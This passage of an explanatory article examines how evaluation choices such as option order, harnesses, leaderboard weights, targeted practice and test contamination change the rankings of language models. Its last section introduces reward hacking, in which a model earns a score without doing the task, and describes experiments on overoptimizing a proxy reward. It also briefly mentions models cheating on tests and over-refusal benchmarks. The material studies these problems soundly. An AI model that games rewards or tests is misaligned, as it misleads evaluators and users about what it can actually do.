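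Option order affects scores because a model may favour a particular letter or position when it is unsure. Suppose model A can answer 60% of four-option questions and picks the first option on the rest, while model B can answer 62% and chooses at random on the rest. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions, A scores 70% and B 71.5%. If the first option is correct 40% of the time, A scores 76% and B still scores 71.5%. Evaluators can remove A's advantage by asking every question in four rotated orders and averaging the scores.

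A test of over-refusal needs a rule for answers that comply but begin with a warning. If the rule counts them as refusals, only cautious models lose points. Similarly, a rule about whether to count solutions obtained by cheating affects only the models that cheat. In long tasks, the harness also controls what a model can remember. A harness that discards earlier reasoning does more harm to a model trained to rely on that reasoning than to one that writes its conclusions into visible notes.

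*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that such details matter. Changing the order of the options or the method of selecting an answer on popular multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU moved models by up to eight places in the ranking. This is compatible with the high tau that other researchers found after rewording MMLU's questions, because tau can stay high even if one model moves a long way.

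### A flip test for pairs of models

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, devised a simple count to test whether an evaluator's choices can reverse a pair of models. They score both models under every configuration on a fixed list. *N*₁ is the number of configurations in which the first model wins, *N*₂ the number in which the second wins, and *N* the total, including ties. Then

flip rate = min(*N*₁, *N*₂) / *N*.

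The flip rate is the share of configurations that rank the two models in the less common order. It is 0 if one of the models never beats the other, and it cannot exceed 0.5. If it is above 0, an evaluator can reverse the ranking by picking another configuration from the list, but the flip rate doesn't show how large either model's lead was.

Li and colleagues tested three downloadable models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral and Yi families. They combined four prompt templates with zero, three or five worked examples to make 12 prompts, and scored each prompt in four ways. Three of these extracted an answer from the model's text, each at a different level of randomness, and the fourth compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. This makes 48 configurations for each of four benchmarks. The fifth benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, has only 12 because it can only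 be scored by comparing probabilities. Across the three models, there are 612 scores.

For each benchmark, the table shows the flip rate of the least stable pair and how many of the six possible orders of the three models appeared.

| Benchmark | Subject | Flip rate, all configurations | Flip rate, extracted answers | Flip rate, option probabilities | Orders seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0 | 5 |
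| BBQ | Social bias | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 5 |
| XSTest | Over-refusal | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could rank the three models in any of the six possible orders by choosing among plausible settings, though one order appeared only at the highest level of randomness. All six orders still appeared when Li and colleagues kept only the configurations in which the program could read at least 95% of every model's answers, so failures of answer extraction don't explain the result.

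The number of orders that appear is a poor guide to how often each one occurs, however. If three equally good models fell into a random order under each of 48 configurations, there would be a more than 99.9% chance of seeing all six possible orders at least once. XSTest also has the lowest flip rate of the four benchmarks with 48 configurations, so its typical verdicts are more stable than TruthfulQA's. If there are no ties, one model in the least stable XSTest pair wins under 34 configurations and the other under 14, and two evaluators who picked different configurations at random would disagree about the pair 42% of the time. On TruthfulQA the split would be 25 to 23, and they would disagree 51% of the time.

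Small leads probably account for some of the flips. Each benchmark had just under 300 items, and Li and colleagues counted a lead of any size, so a swap between two models one item apart counted as much as a large reversal. But under each of four configurations, the order on TruthfulQA stayed the same across three random subsets of its items. Running the models at higher numerical precision also preserved the order in 17 of 18 comparisons, so not every technical choice matters.

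The result shows that a claim such as "model A refuses less than model B" is incomplete unless it states the settings. It doesn't show how often published safety rankings would reverse, because it covers three small models and a list of settings that Li and colleagues compiled by hand.

Evaluation packages can in effect run different tests under the same benchmark name. Li and colleagues ran Qwen through three widely used packages with nominally the same settings, and its scores varied by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. One package compared the probabilities of whole answers, while another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D.

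### Memory handling in ARC-AGI-3

Harness effects can be much larger for *agents*, models that take many actions in sequence. ARC-AGI-3, for example, scores a model by comparing the number of actions it needs in each game with the number people need. Frontier models scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and applies *compaction*, which summarizes a conversation when it grows too long.

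| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, but they come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the adapter added 36 points. Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but only 3 with the adapter, so the harness also affects how well the benchmark separates configurations of the same model. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, each score comes from a single run, so chance may partly explain why low effort scored lower than no reasoning effort.

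OpenAI had described the mechanism about five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness of the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

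### Comparing scores across harnesses

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a mismatched comparison that spread widely after Astra's launch, including in TNW's own coverage: Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The gap of 92.1 points is the sum of two parts:

(62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2.

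The first part is the difference between the models in the same harness. The second is the effect of changing Astra's harness, which gives no information about Sol. Astra is also far ahead on the Standard harness, so here the mismatch exaggerates the gap but doesn't reverse the order.

The order of Sol and Claude Opus 5 is less clear. In the official harness, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI then compared a score of 38.3% for Sol with Opus 5's 30.2%, which would put Sol first. But OpenAI had changed the harness only for Sol, and Sol's 38.3% is from the public games, while Opus 5's score is from the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish. ARC Prize expects models to do better on the semi-private games, yet Sol did worse on them in the official harness, so there is no simple way to convert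 one score into the other. OpenAI also ran Sol at maximum effort, while ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

A fair comparison would also need Opus 5's score with its own memory features. TNW reports that Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when run with a harness built by Nvidia. If so, Sol's claimed lead reflected which model had the better harness at the time.

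Sorting the ARC-AGI-3 column in ARC Prize's *Results* runs into the same problem. The column lists 99.95% for GPT-6, which only the adapter could have produced, and 7.78% for GPT-5.6, which came from the Standard harness. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is between them at 72.44%. Sonnet leads Astra by about 10 points if that is a Standard score, but trails by more than 25 if it is an adapter score. ARC Prize's policy is to label the harness used for each result, and readers need that label to rank these two models.

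François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer if testers report both the settings and the cost. In his reply to OpenAI, quoted by The Decoder, he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. Such a harness can contain much of the solution. The Decoder also reported tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar environment with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Retained reasoning gives a model no information about the games, but Chollet acknowledges that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue".

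Differences between testers matter less when they are small compared with the gap between models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that models carry out through a computer's command line, Anthropic reports 57.9% for Astra, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, reports 60%. These scores differ by 2.1 points, and both are at least 6.4 points below the 66.4% that Anthropic reports for its own Claude Opus 5.5. The 66.4% and 60% come from different testers, but Opus 5.5 would have to score more than 6.4 points lower under Artificial Analysis's procedure for Astra to overtake it there.

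### Weights and the fragility of first place

Many leaderboards average several benchmarks, and the choice of positive weights can change which of two models ranks higher only if each model wins on at least one benchmark. Suppose model A scores 80 and 50 on two tests and model B scores 70 and 58. With equal weights, A leads by 65 to 64, but B leads if the second test's weight is 56% or more.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks 4,576 models by their average on six benchmarks. Two of these, MMLU-Pro and the reasoning test BBH, rank the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Even with this overlap, dropping MMLU-Pro moved the leader to fourth place and shifted 1,477 models, about a third, by more than 100 places. The new ranking still had a tau of 0.946 with the old one.

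Removing MMLU-Pro had this effect because it also changed the weights. MMLU-Pro and BBH together made up a third of the old average, and BBH alone makes up a fifth of the new one. Whatever the two tests have in common therefore counts for less, and the other four benchmarks count for more.

Because the list is so long, many models could move while tau stayed high. The 4,576 models form about 10.5 million pairs, and a tau of 0.946 means that 2.7% of those pairs, or roughly 283,000, changed order. The average model therefore changed places with about 124 others. A 100-point scale has about 46 models per point on average, so a small change in score is enough to pass many of them, and 100 places is only 2% of the list.

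The leader falls to fourth if just three models overtake it, and those three pairs have almost no effect on a tau calculated from 10.5 million pairs. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, so the leaderboard was still a good way to identify a group of strong models, but a less reliable way to pick the best one.

Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 sets of random weights at each of several levels of variation. The first column below shows how far a benchmark's weight typically deviates from the equal share of 16.7%, calculated from the distributions they used.

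| Typical deviation of a weight (percentage points) | Leader changes |
|---|---|
| 4.8 | 12% |
| 6.7 | 19% |
| 14 | 38% |
| 29 | 63% |

The paper concludes that first place depends on the weighting convention and is not a robust property of the benchmarks. That seems too strong for moderate changes, since one model out of 4,576 stayed first in 81% of draws at the second level. The conclusion better fits the wider variation at the third level, where 23 different models reached first place.

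Weights matter most when the benchmarks rank models differently. If two standardized scores have correlation *r*, their equally weighted average has a correlation of √((1 + *r*)/2) with each. Sha and Zhao prove that no other positive weights can raise the lower of the two correlations above this limit. Across all 4,576 models, the mathematics benchmark MATH and the reasoning benchmark MuSR have a correlation of about 0.5, so the limit is 0.87. In a selected group of 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation is −0.64 and the limit is 0.42. An average of the two tests is therefore a reasonable guide to either ability across all the models, but a poor one within the selected group.

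### What a common protocol would settle

If evaluators tested every model under one published protocol, the swings caused only by mismatched procedures would disappear. These include the 22-point spread between packages for the same Qwen model and the 37 points that the adapter added to Astra's lead over Sol. An evaluator who committed to a protocol in advance could no longer choose the XSTest ranking they preferred. Li and colleagues offer a template for recording the settings next to each score, but they acknowledge that someone could still pick favourable settings and disclose them.

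Testing every model with the same settings would hide the differences in how models respond to those settings, but would not remove them. Li and colleagues divided the variation in their extracted-answer scores by source. On three of the four benchmarks, the settings alone accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model did, but an effect that raises or lowers every model's score equally cannot change the ranking. Interactions, which include the models' different responses to the same settings, accounted for another 41% to 54% of the variation.

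Whether such a difference should count depends on how people will use the model. A model that doesn't follow the required answer format is a worse choice for software that has to parse its answers, even if those answers are correct as often as its rivals'. A tendency to pick the first option matters less to someone who will never ask multiple-choice questions. Astra's reliance on retained reasoning is a weakness only for customers whose software discards that reasoning.

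Testing every model the same way can also favour one company. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both harnesses so that readers can compare models within each. If the models rank differently in the two harnesses, each ranking may be right for a different use.

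Publishing a composite score's weights would likewise let anyone reproduce its ranking, but the models would still have different strengths. The model that ranked first on the Open LLM Leaderboard under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, so by that measure it was a poor choice for someone who mainly needs mathematics.

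## Experiments with training aimed at a benchmark

A published score doesn't show how much a developer prepared its model for the test. In experiments, researchers can measure how preparation affects a ranking because they choose what each model trains on before scoring it. The training they have tried ranges from practice on ordinary multiple-choice questions to the test answers themselves.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

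In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 56 *base models*, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. A base model has learned to predict text but has not had the further training that makes a chatbot. The researchers split the models into those from before November 2023 and those from after, because around then developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding instructions and answers to the training text.

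A newer model may score higher simply because its developer spent more on training it. To allow for this, the researchers estimated each model's *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations in its training, from its size and the amount of text it trained on. They then fitted the equation

*A* = *r* + α max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N*,

where *A* is accuracy, *r* is the accuracy of guessing, *C* is compute and α is the rate at which accuracy rises with log *C*. Below the threshold *c*, models do no better than guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute. It came to 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

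The researchers then trained every model further on the same data. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, with three passes through each set. Afterwards, newer and older models with equal pretraining compute differed by only half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. The older models caught up because they gained far more from the extra training, and some that had scored no better than guessing made double-digit gains.

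The result held when the researchers moved the dividing date by a few months, and when they chose the fine-tuning settings on MMLU to favour the newer models. It is less precise for GSM8K. In a related calculation, the standard error of the newer models' remaining lead is 0.9 points on MMLU but 3.2 on GSM8K, so a real GSM8K lead of up to about 6 points is still possible.

Such an advantage can easily reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose an older model's extra compute is worth 4 points on MMLU. A newer model with the typical advantage of 7.3 points leads by 3.3, but after equal practice the older model leads by about 4. Across all 56 models, scores still rose with compute, although differences in practice weakened the relationship. Between a newer and an older model of equal compute, however, the lead mainly reflected which one had practised more.

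### The same questions in two formats

Equal scores after practice could mean that the newer models had already practised, or that the practice hid a real difference. To check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the older models for one pass through the practice data. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' actual lead. Further practice for both the copies and the originals reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

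They also changed the format of two other tests, the science questions of ARC-Challenge and the commonsense questions of HellaSwag. Evaluators usually score these by *cloze*, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the text of each answer. In that format, newer and older models of equal compute differed by 0.1 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When the researchers listed the answers as lettered options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points on the same questions. After all the models had been trained on questions with lettered options, the differences shrank to 1.4 and 0.9 points.

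The reverse change, switching MMLU to cloze scoring, cut the newer models' lead from about 7 points to less than 1. Memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the lead, since a model that had memorized the answers should have done better in either format. The newer models were better at picking an answer by letter, so MMLU scores no longer showed which of two models with equal compute knew more.

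There is no comparable control for GSM8K. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may well teach a model mathematics, and a newer model that can solve such problems without that training has an ability the older one still has to gain. The experiment shows that the two could become about equally good after training, which matters to someone who plans to fine-tune them, but the original GSM8K ranking may have been right for someone who will use them unchanged.

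Comparisons between model families were also distorted by differences in how much each had trained on material resembling the tests. Before adjusting for this, Qwen 1.5 models beat Llama 2 and Pythia models trained with similar compute, and every Pythia model did no better than chance. Qwen 1.5's developers had included instruction data in the training text, whereas Pythia's training text probably contained little that resembled the tests. After equal training on test-like material, the scores of all three families rose with compute in much the same way.

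The adjustment reduced the newer models' lead less on some harder tests, from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the most difficult MATH problems. Both remaining leads were statistically significant. The practice questions may have been poorly suited to these tests, since most of the questions had four answer options and MMLU-Pro has ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 to 1.6 points, and the lead was no longer significant. Real progress may explain part of the leads that remained.

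### Emergent abilities

Researchers call an ability *emergent* if small models seem to lack it and it appears rather suddenly in larger ones. Among the older models, MMLU scores stayed near chance up to about 10²² operations, the compute used to train Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model. After the models trained on 64,000 practice examples, this threshold fell about twentyfold, to about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly the compute used to train Pythia's 410-million-parameter model. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before practice and 95% after it.

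Other researchers had attributed emergence to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement until a model's answers are fully correct. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a sharp rise on MMLU even with the Brier score, which depends on how much probability a model gives to each answer. Much of the apparent jump came from models learning to handle the multiple-choice format.

This also affects rankings. Before practice, MMLU could not rank the smaller models by what they knew, because they were all guessing. Practice raised most of them above chance, and their scores then followed compute closely.

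After the adjustment, the improvement since November 2023 in the best accuracy available at each level of compute was also about six times smaller on MMLU and five times smaller on GSM8K. Newer models had still improved in running cost. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters nearly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, which took similar compute to train but costs much more to run.

### Equal practice on 24 benchmarks

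If benchmarks disagree because models have had unequal practice for them, giving every model the same practice should bring the rankings closer together. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), using 24 benchmarks and 61 models from six families, none larger than 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, which gave 1,464 fine-tuned models.

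Across the 276 pairs of the 24 benchmarks, the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after fine-tuning. Tau rose for 274 of the pairs. Two benchmarks typically ranked about 440 of the 1,830 possible model pairs in opposite orders before fine-tuning and about 220 after it.

The largest changes involved NQ-Open, which asks factual questions and requires a written answer. One was in its agreement with WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When Zhang and colleagues counted statistically insignificant gaps as ties, tau between the two rankings rose from −0.10 before fine-tuning to 0.78 after it. Unrelated rankings of 61 models often produce a tau of −0.10, so the two rankings were almost unrelated before fine-tuning rather than reversed.

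Putting five worked examples in the prompt is a milder form of preparation, and it raised the average tau less, to 0.61.

Benchmarks that agree with each other can still be wrong in the same way, so the researchers also compared their rankings with *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). They measured it on text written in 2025, after the models' release. The average tau between perplexity and benchmark rankings rose from 0.48 to 0.74 when they fine-tuned the models for both. For base models, perplexity *before* any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average tau of 0.78. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have revealed an existing order rather than created one.

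For models trained to follow instructions, the same tau was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues explain that such training tends to improve benchmark scores but make models worse at predicting ordinary text. Few users, however, need a chatbot to predict text such as encyclopedia articles.

### What a nearly rank-one table means

The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If one kind of strength explained everything, each score would follow the rule

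score = benchmark average + model strength × benchmark weight.

Suppose three models have strengths of 1, 0 and −1. One benchmark has an average of 60 and a weight of 20, so the models score 80, 60 and 40 on it. Another has an average of 40 and a weight of 10, so they score 50, 40 and 30. Subtracting each benchmark's average leaves a table whose columns are multiples of each other, which is called a *rank one* table. If all the weights are positive, every benchmark ranks the models in the same order, and a model's score on one benchmark determines its scores on all the others.

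Real tables never fit the rule exactly, so principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the strengths and weights that account for as much of the variation as possible. A single strength accounted for 70% of the variation in the original scores and 86% after fine-tuning. Among the 26 Qwen models, the figure rose from 74% to 93%. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting table "essentially rank one" and conclude that much of the apparent variety in the models' strengths came from differences in practice.

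Model strength in this sense rises with training compute, and the largest models have 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. With such a wide range, a single number would probably explain most of the differences in scores on almost any set of language tests. The remaining 14% of the differences matters most to someone comparing models of similar strength.

### Models of the same size

Zhang and colleagues also calculated the average tau between benchmarks separately for models of similar size.

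| Parameters (billions) | Average tau, models as released | Average tau, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Fine-tuning increased agreement in every group, but agreement often remained low. At a tau of 0.28, two benchmarks rank a pair of models in the same order only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Zhang and colleagues expected low agreement because comparing models of similar size removes most of the differences between them. But buyers often choose among models of similar size, because size determines the hardware required. For these buyers, fine-tuning models before testing makes one benchmark better at predicting results on another, but the predictions are still poor.

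Model families show the same pattern. Agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.88 among the Pythia models, which differ greatly in size, but only from 0.25 to 0.30 among the Yi models, which used similar amounts of compute.

The choice of benchmarks may have made the method look somewhat better. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models didn't improve with fine-tuning, and agreement might have risen less on those. But they also left out one whose original ranking conflicted with nearly all the others, and leaving it out made ordinary testing look better.

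### Objections to fine-tuning before the test

The most basic objection is that the test then measures what a model can become rather than what it can do now. Zhang and colleagues accept this and call what the test measures *model potential*. The earlier version of their paper, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), recommended the procedure as a default part of benchmarking, but the later version presents it as a complement to ordinary testing, which they still consider useful for judging whether a model is ready to deploy.

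Users who deploy models as released might do better to pick a benchmark close to their own application. Zhang and colleagues reply that even benchmarks of the same skill rank models differently when the models have not been fine-tuned for them. For example, the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, had a tau of only 0.55 before fine-tuning and 0.84 after it. They add that no benchmark matches an application exactly and that many organizations adapt a model before using it. The last point is strong for a company that plans to fine-tune an open model, but much weaker for one that pays for access to a finished model and changes only the prompt.

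Evaluators also need training data, but many recent benchmarks consist only of a test. Zhang and colleagues recommend that designers publish training data in future. Practice questions written for other benchmarks may be a partial substitute, since they removed most of the newer models' lead on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in the experiments on question format. A mismatch between the practice questions and the test can greatly reduce the benefit, as it did on MMLU-Pro. None of the 24 benchmarks tests agents that act over many steps, so the evidence for the method doesn't extend to such tests, which companies now often quote.

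The method also leaves out models that companies don't let outsiders fine-tune. The authors blame the companies for this and argue that the method would give them a reason to allow outside fine-tuning.

Another problem is computing time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 hours on H100 chips to fine-tune their models and about 400 to test them. Zhang and colleagues answer that evaluators will need fewer benchmarks if each ranking predicts the others. That may be true for models of very different sizes, but the low agreement between rankings of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters suggests that evaluators would still need several benchmarks to compare those models.

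Banning targeted practice would avoid all this, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider a ban unenforceable. They compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where training at altitude gave runners an advantage and the organizers let everyone do it instead of prohibiting it. Equal practice also reduces what a developer can gain from further preparation, at least in the game between developers.

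### Models trained to repair software

Training a model for one programming benchmark may not help it much on other programming tasks. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) examined seven publicly available models that other teams had fine-tuned to raise scores on SWE-bench. Those teams trained the models on *trajectories*, step-by-step records of an agent repairing software.

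Shibaev and colleagues built three tests from Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Any general improvement in the fine-tuned models' programming should have been easiest to see on this familiar code. In the first test, the model writes the body of a function from a description. In the second, it completes a half-written function, and in the third, it finds and repairs a broken one using an error report. Each test has 359 items, and the researchers checked the answers by running Django's own test suite. They also used 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems.

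JetBrains Research's *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* (2026), a summary by the same team, reports that the seven models made large gains on SWE-bench over the models they started from. But on the three Django tests and LiveCodeBench, declines outnumbered gains. No model improved on all four, and only DeepSWE-Preview improved more often than it declined.

The team also fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models on each Django task separately. They put related parts of the code on the same side of the train-test split to keep near-copies of the test items out of the training data. Every model improved clearly on the task it was trained on, but improved only weakly or got worse on the other tasks.

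A higher SWE-bench score was therefore a poor guide to whether a fine-tuned model had become better or worse at the other tasks. Where a model declined, the original version scored higher than the fine-tuned one, reversing their order on SWE-bench. A small decline could be chance, because a score near 50% on 359 items has a standard error of 2.6 points.

The testing method may also have put the fine-tuned models at a disadvantage. They had been trained to work through a repository with tools, but the tests required an answer in a single response. Shibaev and colleagues left the tools out to isolate the effect of training on the model itself. A model that does worse under those conditions could still be the better choice for use as an agent.

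Rankings of models without this fine-tuning also changed between tasks. Qwen3-32B scores higher than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on SWE-bench but lower at completing Django functions. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the SWE-bench scores came from earlier reports rather than a common test. Qwen2.5-Coder may also be better at completion because it specializes in code.

These results are consistent with the higher agreement after train-before-test. A model's gain on one task need not help it on another, but if every model practices for every task, the same models may still score highest across tasks. The two sets of experiments suggest that practice carries over more easily between tests with the same format than between tests on the same subject. Practice on questions with lettered answer choices helped with similar questions from other benchmarks, whereas practice on one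 Django task helped little with other tasks in the same codebase.

### When leaked answers matter

Training on the test answers can raise a model's score a lot or hardly at all. In *The Contamination Paradox*, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) call test leakage both "potent" and "negligible". Controlled experiments show that much of this difference depends on how often and when a model sees the answers.

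*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted answers from seven benchmarks into models' training text. The more copies the text contained, the more scores rose. When the copies appeared only early in training, their effect largely faded as training continued. But 144 copies still had a statistically significant effect after further training on five times as much data as a standard rule recommends for a model of that size. A few copies on old web pages may therefore hardly affect a score, while the effect of answers in the last stage of training has no time to fade.

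*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which larger models gained more than smaller ones from the same leaked items. If the larger models are also the better ones, a leak that reaches every model widens the gaps between their scores and preserves their ranking.

Heavy fine-tuning on the answers can have the opposite effect. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) deliberately contaminated several models this way. With its most intensive training recipe, three of them gained 20.6, 22.0 and 54.7 points on GSM8K. Two models that started 30 points apart could swap ranks if the weaker one gained 54.7 points and the stronger one 20.6. Weak models have more room to gain because no score can exceed 100%. On MMLU, the same three models gained only 4.9 to 7.1 points, so unequal gains could reverse only small leads.

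The contaminated models predicted ordinary text about as well as before. Their benchmark scores rose without any sign of general improvement, so comparing a model's scores before and after contamination doesn't show whether it became more capable overall. This isn't a reversal, because the models didn't get worse.

### A worse model with a higher score

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 show a reversal, in which targeted training puts a model ahead of a better one. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports one of the clearest. It compares three fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One trained on 15,000 clean examples and another on 1.2 million. The third trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every question in six benchmarks, about 13,700 examples in all. The table gives their scores in percent. The scores for GPQA-Diamond,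 a set of difficult science questions, are calculated from the published averages.

| Benchmark | 15,000 clean examples | 10,000 clean examples plus leaked tests | 1.2 million clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | 50.8 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.7 | 59.1 | 50.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.7 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 62.5 |
| Minerva Math | 34.0 | 44.5 | 37.5 |
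| AMC 2023 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| Average | 42.5 | 53.3 | 61.2 |

The contaminated model beats the model trained on 1.2 million clean examples by 8.2 points on GPQA-Diamond and 7.0 on Minerva Math, but it is almost certainly worse at solving problems. It loses on the other four benchmarks, by up to 22.5 points, even though it was trained on their questions three times and the clean model was never trained on them.

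The better model still has the higher average score, because the leak raised scores much less on some tests than on others. On AMC 2023, the contaminated model did no better than the model trained on 15,000 clean examples. A developer who had leaked only Minerva Math and reported only that score could have hidden this difference.

The experiment reverses the order of one pair of models on two benchmarks. To show a reversal across a whole ranking, researchers would need many models with different amounts of targeted training, and an independent test on which the models with higher benchmark scores usually did worse. The seven SWE-bench models come closest to this, but the results compare each one with the model it started from rather than with the other six. They show that gains often fail to carry over to other programming, but not that the model with the highest SWE-bench score does worst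 there.

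## Reward hacking: experiments with imperfect scorers and audits of agent benchmarks

A model trained for a benchmark usually still has to do the benchmark's tasks, but a model that reward hacks gets the score without doing them. Researchers can study this in controlled experiments by keeping a second, better measure out of the optimization and tracking how the score diverges from it.

### Past the peak of a proxy reward

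Developers train many chatbots against a *reward model*, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Its predictions are only a *proxy* for what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a language model is optimized against such a proxy for a long time. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to supply the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold reward.

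They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, repeated training steps change the model itself so that its answers earn more proxy reward. To measure how far either method had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the optimized system gives the same answers with the same probabilities as the starting model and grows as the two move apart. For best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward followed

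*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where *R* is the gain over the starting model, and *a* and *b* are positive constants fitted separately for each method.

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where its slope, *a* − 2*bd*, is zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), where its slope, *a* − *b* ln *d* − *b*, is zero. Beyond these points, optimization raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. The entire gain in gold reward is lost at twice the peak distance under best-of-*n* and at about 2.7 times the peak distance under reinforcement learning.

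The following example uses illustrative rather than measured values, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25. The expected proxy reward always rises with *n* because there are more answers to choose from.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Rank by proxy reward | Gold reward | Rank by gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1 | 0.66 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.95 | 2 |
| 150 | 3 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.83 | 3 |

The proxy puts only two of the six pairs in the right order, so tau is −0.33. If the comparison had stopped at *n* = 150, tau would have been 1. A proxy that ranks lightly optimized systems perfectly can thus rank heavily optimized ones backwards.

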